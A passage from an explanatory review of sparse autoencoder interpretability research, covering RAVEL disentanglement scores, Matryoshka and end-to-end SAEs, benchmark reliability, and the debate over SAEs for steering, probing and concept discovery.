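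Absorption would be especially harmful in a test that separates countries from continents. If the India feature also encodes "Asia", replacing it with a France feature changes the continent along with the country. Chaudhary and Geiger didn't check for absorption, so it is only a possible explanation for the side effects they saw.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct the vector several times, using larger and larger portions of its feature list. With nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the reconstruction loss is

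$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert x - \left(W_d^{(m_j)} f^{(m_j)} + b_d\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

where the superscript $(m_j)$ means that only the first $m_j$ features take part. The smallest portion has too few features to give every country its own, so it does better with an Asia feature that is active for Indian cities too. More specific features can come later in the list without taking over that job.

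In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than other SAEs. Their lead on other metrics is clearest when 40 to 200 features are active per token, and often disappears above that.

### Sparsity and leftover error

RAVEL scores tended to be highest for SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that strict sparsity forces several concepts into each active feature, which makes the concepts harder to separate. The scoring may also contribute, because it doesn't limit how many features a mask can swap or reward swapping fewer, though a person trying to read the features would prefer a short list.

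Karvonen and colleagues also tested a possible remedy for reconstruction damage. After the swap, one can add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in the base vector:

$$h' = W_d f' + b_d + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $f'$ is the list of features after the swap. With this correction, if no features are swapped, the result is exactly the original vector, so inserting the SAE can't by itself lower the score. They use the correction in some of their other tests, but on RAVEL it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out there.

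The likely reason is that the leftover error comes from the base city. If the SAE missed some of the information that Paris is in France, adding the error back restores that information and works against the swap to Japan. That would fit their finding that the correction also lowered the Cause score. The trade-off could be very different for the GPT-2 SAEs that destroyed half or more of the model's answers, because there were far more answers to recover. Chaudhary and Geiger's procedure doesn't add the error back.

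### End-to-end training again

The two Apollo SAEs, which Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's predictions, did badly on GPT-2 small. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, offers a cleaner test of that kind of training on Gemma 2 2B. His loss gives equal weight to reconstructing the vector and to preserving the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

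He resets $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms are the same size. SAEs trained with this loss throughout scored notably lower on RAVEL than SAEs trained only to reconstruct, although they preserved the model's predictions well. This agrees with the GPT-2 result and makes it less likely that the Apollo scores were peculiar to those particular SAEs.

Karvonen also tried training SAEs the ordinary way and using the loss only in a brief final stage of 15 million tokens. RAVEL scores rose substantially for ReLU SAEs and fell somewhat for top-k SAEs. He suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because they reconstruct less accurately and suffer from shrinkage.

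It is still unclear why full end-to-end training hurts. One possible reason is that the method needs whole passages in order, so it can't shuffle hidden vectors from different texts as ordinary SAE training does. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to how the model computes, and that the model's own representations may be more tangled than those that score well on the benchmark.

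### How reliable the RAVEL score is

Chaudhary and Geiger reported no repeated runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supplied some for SAEBench, which he had helped to write. He ran its tests five times with different random seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| RAVEL score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 |
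| Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 |
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 |

The disentangle score varies by only 0.2% of its mean, and Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is enough to be meaningful. A version with 16,000 features scored 0.696, so quadrupling the number of features raised the score by about 0.01. Both SAEs scored about 0.16 or 0.17 below SAEBench's skyline of 0.87.

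The disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Isolation, varies much less than either of them. If the two varied independently, its standard deviation would be about 0.013, not 0.001, so when one rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. The tradeoff seems to differ between runs, with some masks changing the target more often and others doing less damage elsewhere. A stable disentangle score therefore doesn't mean that the masks select the same features each time.

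Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, to see which metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation in training. Only seven of 34 metrics, including the disentangle score, could do so with confidence. Two other SAEBench tests, on which Matryoshka SAEs had also looked strong, did so badly in his audit that he advises against using them. The Matryoshka lead on RAVEL is therefore better evidence than the lead on those two tests.

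A metric can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other metrics for this problem using artificial data built from 16,384 known features, which let him calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. He couldn't check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model to answer questions about real entities.

He did run RAVEL on deliberately broken SAEs. Shuffling the decoder's directions cut the disentangle score from 0.697 to 0.290, and replacing the SAE's weights with random ones gave 0.291. This is a fairly weak check, because a broken decoder returns a useless vector, and the model then stops answering correctly whichever features the mask swaps. The drop shows that RAVEL detects bad reconstruction, but not that it ranks two SAEs that both reconstruct well by how cleanly they separate concepts.

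The audit included an SAE for GPT-2 small but no RAVEL score for it, because SAEBench's version of RAVEL has data only for Gemma 2 2B.

### Why the scores don't line up

Chanin's 0.706 looks much better than the SAE averages of 49 to 64 in MIB, and about equal to the OpenAI SAE's 70 to 73 on GPT-2 small. Neither comparison is sound. DAS shows how much depends on the set-up, because the method is nearly the same each time:

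| Test | Model | What the score covers | DAS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Five entity types, best layer | 60 to 66 |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 small | 40 cities, two attributes, layers 1 and 5 | 94 to 96 |
| Mueller and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cities, three attributes, average over layers | 57 to 75 |
| Mueller and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cities, three attributes, best layer | 67 to 85 |
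| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cities and Nobel laureates, six attributes | 87 |

The DAS score ranges from 57 to 87 on Gemma 2 2B alone. An average over all layers includes layers where the city's token no longer affects the answer. SAEBench keeps the entities and prompts that the model handles best, which probably makes its test easier. The tests also differ in whether the entities or prompts are new to the method, and in how long each method trains.

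The choice of attributes also changes the floor. Most Nobel laureates are men, so two laureates picked at random usually share a gender, and swapping gender between them leaves the right answer unchanged. Unless the experimenter excludes such pairs, a mask that does nothing gets credit for them, as it does for two cities on the same continent.

SAE scores are therefore informative only when compared with scores for neurons, DAS and a do-nothing control on the same test. Karvonen and colleagues describe no neuron baseline for RAVEL, so SAEBench can show that one SAE is better than another, but not that either is better than using no SAE. Training a mask over the neurons at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on SAEBench's own examples would show whether the SAE score of 0.706 is better than using the neurons directly.

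## Evidence from other tasks, and the dispute over what a fair test is

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAEs could help change the country GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, which few people need to do. In 2025, several groups tested SAEs on more practical tasks, such as steering what a model writes or detecting harmful requests. The wider debate over whether SAEs are useful has mostly concerned those results.

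### How critics have used the GPT-2 paper

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they knew of only two papers showing that SAEs fail to help on a downstream task: Chaudhary and Geiger's, and one about removing bioweapon knowledge from a model. They say Chaudhary and Geiger found SAE features worse than neurons at separating geographic data. That summary is accurate for three of the four SAEs, but the OpenAI SAE roughly tied with neurons.

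In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on tiny transformers that had learned artificial grammars. One SAE feature was active only on adjectives, but forcing it to values across its whole range had no visible effect on the parts of speech the model produced. They expected the same to hold for natural language, and wrote that Chaudhary and Geiger's work "already corroborates several of our claims", without specifying which. The two results are only loosely similar, because Menon and colleagues chose features that correlate with a concept and found that editing them had no visible effect, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger used masks to select features that do change the answer and found side effects on the other attribute.

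There is little sign that Chaudhary and Geiger's paper had much influence on the debate, although SAEBench and MIB cite it for its masking method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) doesn't cite it, even though Geiger is a co-author. Later critiques tend to cite *AxBench* and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. For instance, *Feature Hedging* (2025), which describes a problem SAEs have with correlated features, cites those two for the claim that SAEs underperform baselines. When Google DeepMind researchers explained in 2025 why they were moving away from SAE research, the outside negative results they named were on probing, steering and unlearning.

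### Supervised features on another GPT-2 task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran the experiment closest to Chaudhary and Geiger's, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Like Chaudhary and Geiger, they used GPT-2 small and compared SAEs with features built from knowledge of the task. Their prompts look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

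Their supervised features are just averages. To get a vector for "the name that appears once is Mary", they average the activations over all such prompts and subtract the average over every prompt:

$$u_{\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a(p) \mid \text{name} = \text{Mary}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[a(p)\right]$$

To change Mary to Mike, they subtract one vector and add the other:

$$a' = a - u_{\mathrm{Mary}} + u_{\mathrm{Mike}}$$

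The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from a prompt containing Mike. In the main SAE test, each edit could remove or add at most two features. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, so that an SAE couldn't succeed by replacing the whole activation.

When trained on activations from the task's own prompts, standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised features, while gated SAEs (another variant of the design) and especially top-k SAEs were competitive with them. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse.

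The advantage of top-k over standard SAEs agrees with the GPT-2 RAVEL result. The near tie with supervised features does not, but the name task favours SAEs in several ways. Chaudhary and Geiger's SAEs were trained only on general text. Their skyline was also harder to match, because DAS trains its directions to make the model give the intended answers, while the name task's supervised features are simple averages. Edits on the name task change the original activation directly, which avoids the reconstruction errors that hurt SAEs in the RAVEL test. Finally, the two names can appear in either order, whereas a city's country determines its continent, so country and continent are harder to separate.

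Makelov and colleagues cite Chaudhary and Geiger's paper as one of several that use concepts that are meaningful to people but may not match the ones the model computes with. They took their own three attributes from an earlier study of how GPT-2 small does the name task. The high DAS scores partly address this concern, because they suggest that GPT-2 small does have directions that separate country from continent. However, this evidence depends on the reliability of DAS, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda had questioned in an earlier paper.

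### Steering

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering the user. Wu, Arora and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They sampled 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept should, in principle, have its own SAE feature. For each concept, they generated 144 labelled training examples for the supervised methods.

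To steer with an SAE, they add the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. Another language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. AxBench also tests whether a method can detect the concept in a text. It scores detection by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

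| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

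Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It is one of the simplest supervised methods, and it beat SAEs on both tasks. But supervision didn't guarantee good steering, since the linear probe, also supervised, detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the feature labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain most of the SAE's poor detection. The same change slightly lowered the steering score, so bad labels don't explain that result. Reconstruction error doesn't explain it either, because steering adds a direction to the residual stream without using the SAE's reconstruction.

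AxBench and RAVEL both change the model's activations and check the output, but AxBench steers with only one SAE feature per concept, while a RAVEL mask can swap any number of features. AxBench also doesn't measure whether the change affects related concepts.

### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features are better inputs than raw activations for a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes/no questions, such as whether a news headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

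The main comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, although Kantamneni and colleagues chose those conditions because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

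Part of the study shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. When the SAE probes used each feature's highest value across the whole text, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. That fell to 8.7% once the baselines could combine information across tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says the team repeatedly saw early results that looked good for SAEs, then found a stronger baseline that removed the advantage.

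Some individual SAE features were excellent detectors, although RAVEL tests more than detection. One feature identified Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, even though its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Detectors can also be narrower than they look. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

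### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, disguised with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature wasn't enough to fit the training data, and although about 20 features were, they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

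They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and it did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe on the original vector. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, as the GPT-2 SAEs did with geographic facts.

Along with results from other groups, this led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still kept SAEs as a tool, having used them to find misleading patterns in their own training data, and thought SAEs were promising for debugging unexplained model behaviour. Neel Nanda co-wrote this account, the probing study and the GPT-2 name study, so these results don't come from fully independent groups.

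In AxBench and the two probing studies, most of the baselines that beat SAEs are trained on the whole residual stream with labelled examples, which makes them more like DAS than like the neuron baseline. These studies therefore support Chaudhary and Geiger's finding that SAEs fall well short of supervised methods, but they provide little evidence on whether SAEs are better than neurons.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features separated concepts better than a model's own neurons. They tested several kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets. They scored separation by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of a unit's activations for different concepts, which is zero when two distributions are identical and highest when they don't overlap. SAE features also allowed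 more precise removal of a concept when the edit partly suppressed them.

This is compatible with the RAVEL results. The separability score evaluates units one at a time, and single neurons do poorly on it. A RAVEL mask can combine hundreds of neurons, so it doesn't matter much if each one is hard to interpret. SAE features may well be easier to interpret than neurons but no better for swapping one fact.

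### Whether DAS is a fair comparison

A defender of SAEs can reasonably argue that DAS was bound to do better, since only DAS learns its directions from the intended answers. Chaudhary and Geiger partly concede this by calling DAS a "skyline", or upper bound.

This defence explains why SAEs did worse than DAS, but not why the best SAE only tied with neurons, which get no such training either. Neurons have the advantage of needing no reconstruction, but GPT-2 lost few correct answers when run on the OpenAI SAE's reconstructions.

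Principal components may be a fairer comparison for SAEs, since both come from unlabelled activations. SAEs beat principal components in both the original RAVEL paper and MIB, so they learn something useful for this task beyond the directions of greatest variation. However, they don't consistently beat neurons.

DAS is still needed to interpret a low score. Without it, nobody could tell whether the SAEs had failed to separate country from continent or whether GPT-2 small doesn't separate them at all.

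### Whether trained directions can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention like DAS can give the right answer for the wrong reason. It may change the output through a "dormant parallel pathway", a part of the model that could affect the answer but normally doesn't.

A toy example shows how. Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers. The first tracks the concept, with −1 for one value and 1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on all real text, though later layers would react if it changed. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping either number, or both, does nothing to the answer. But DAS can also swap along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source is $\sqrt{2}$ further along that direction than the base, so the swap gives

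$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model's answer changes as if the edit had been made where the model represents the concept, even though neither number ever carried the concept to the output on real text.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because Makelov and colleagues don't reject this kind of intervention. They ask only for more evidence that the directions it finds are the ones the model uses.

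In the toy example, swapping the whole vector leaves the answer unchanged, which would reveal the illusion. The GPT-2 experiment passes a rough version of that check, since swapping most of the neurons at layer 1 nearly always changed the country. The city's token clearly carries country information that the model uses. It is less certain that DAS separates this information from the continent through pathways the model normally uses. If it doesn't, its scores overstate how separate the two facts are, and the SAEs' lower scores are less of a failure, though the best SAE would still only tie with neurons.

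### Better ways to choose features

Some of the steering results may reflect a poor choice of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score for its relation to the text that activates it and an output score for its effect on what the model writes. They find that features with high output scores steer much better, while those with high input scores steer relatively badly even when they seem relevant to the concept. This would explain why AxBench's labelled examples improved detection but not steering, since AxBench used them to select the features that best recognised the concept.

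SAE results have continued to improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. In the original benchmark, LoRA had scored 0.615 and SAEs 0.165. They also find that high sparsity may not be crucial, which fits the high RAVEL scores of less sparse SAEs in SAEBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal, partly because an SAE can split one concept across several similar features.

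These gains probably won't carry over to the GPT-2 test, because its masks already choose features by their effect on the answer. A mask may still miss the best set of features, though, with only about 1,100 training interventions. Supervised selection also weakens the complaint about DAS, because the SAE then depends on labelled data too.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, Makelov, Monson and Adebayo compared SAE features with steering vectors in small models trained on children's stories, extracting both without labels. In a significant number of cases, a single SAE feature gave a better trade-off between steering the text and keeping it coherent, so differences in steering performance don't always come from supervision.

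### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that critics have been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In steering, probing and unlearning, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method acts on it. Many methods do this well. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the second line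 began, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and researchers confirmed this with interventions.

Peng and colleagues also point out that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has used a feature to form a hypothesis, they can label the data directly for the relevant concept and check the hypothesis without the SAE, whereas steering and detection methods have no such second step.

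Chaudhary and Geiger tested known concepts, since they chose country and continent in advance. Whether their result matters for discovery depends on what the features are used for. If an India feature has absorbed "Asia", someone analysing text would still learn correctly that India is a topic, but someone editing the model would change the continent by accident. Side effects like those in the GPT-2 test therefore hardly matter for analysing headlines. They matter much more for explaining how a model works, as in the rhyming example, because researchers need to know what each feature does.

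There are doubts about discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that many labels in a standard grammar dataset were wrong, but then found that an ordinary probe showed the same thing. SAEs also find features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a sensible-looking feature is weak evidence that the model uses that concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists this problem among the documented limitations of SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has little reason to be persuaded by the case for discovery.

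Researchers have continued to use SAEs for discovery. Peng and colleagues cite a December 2025 toolkit, which Nanda co-wrote, that uses SAE features to analyse text, including differences between models' outputs. SAEs also have some commercial use for known concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about using SAE probes to detect personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company.
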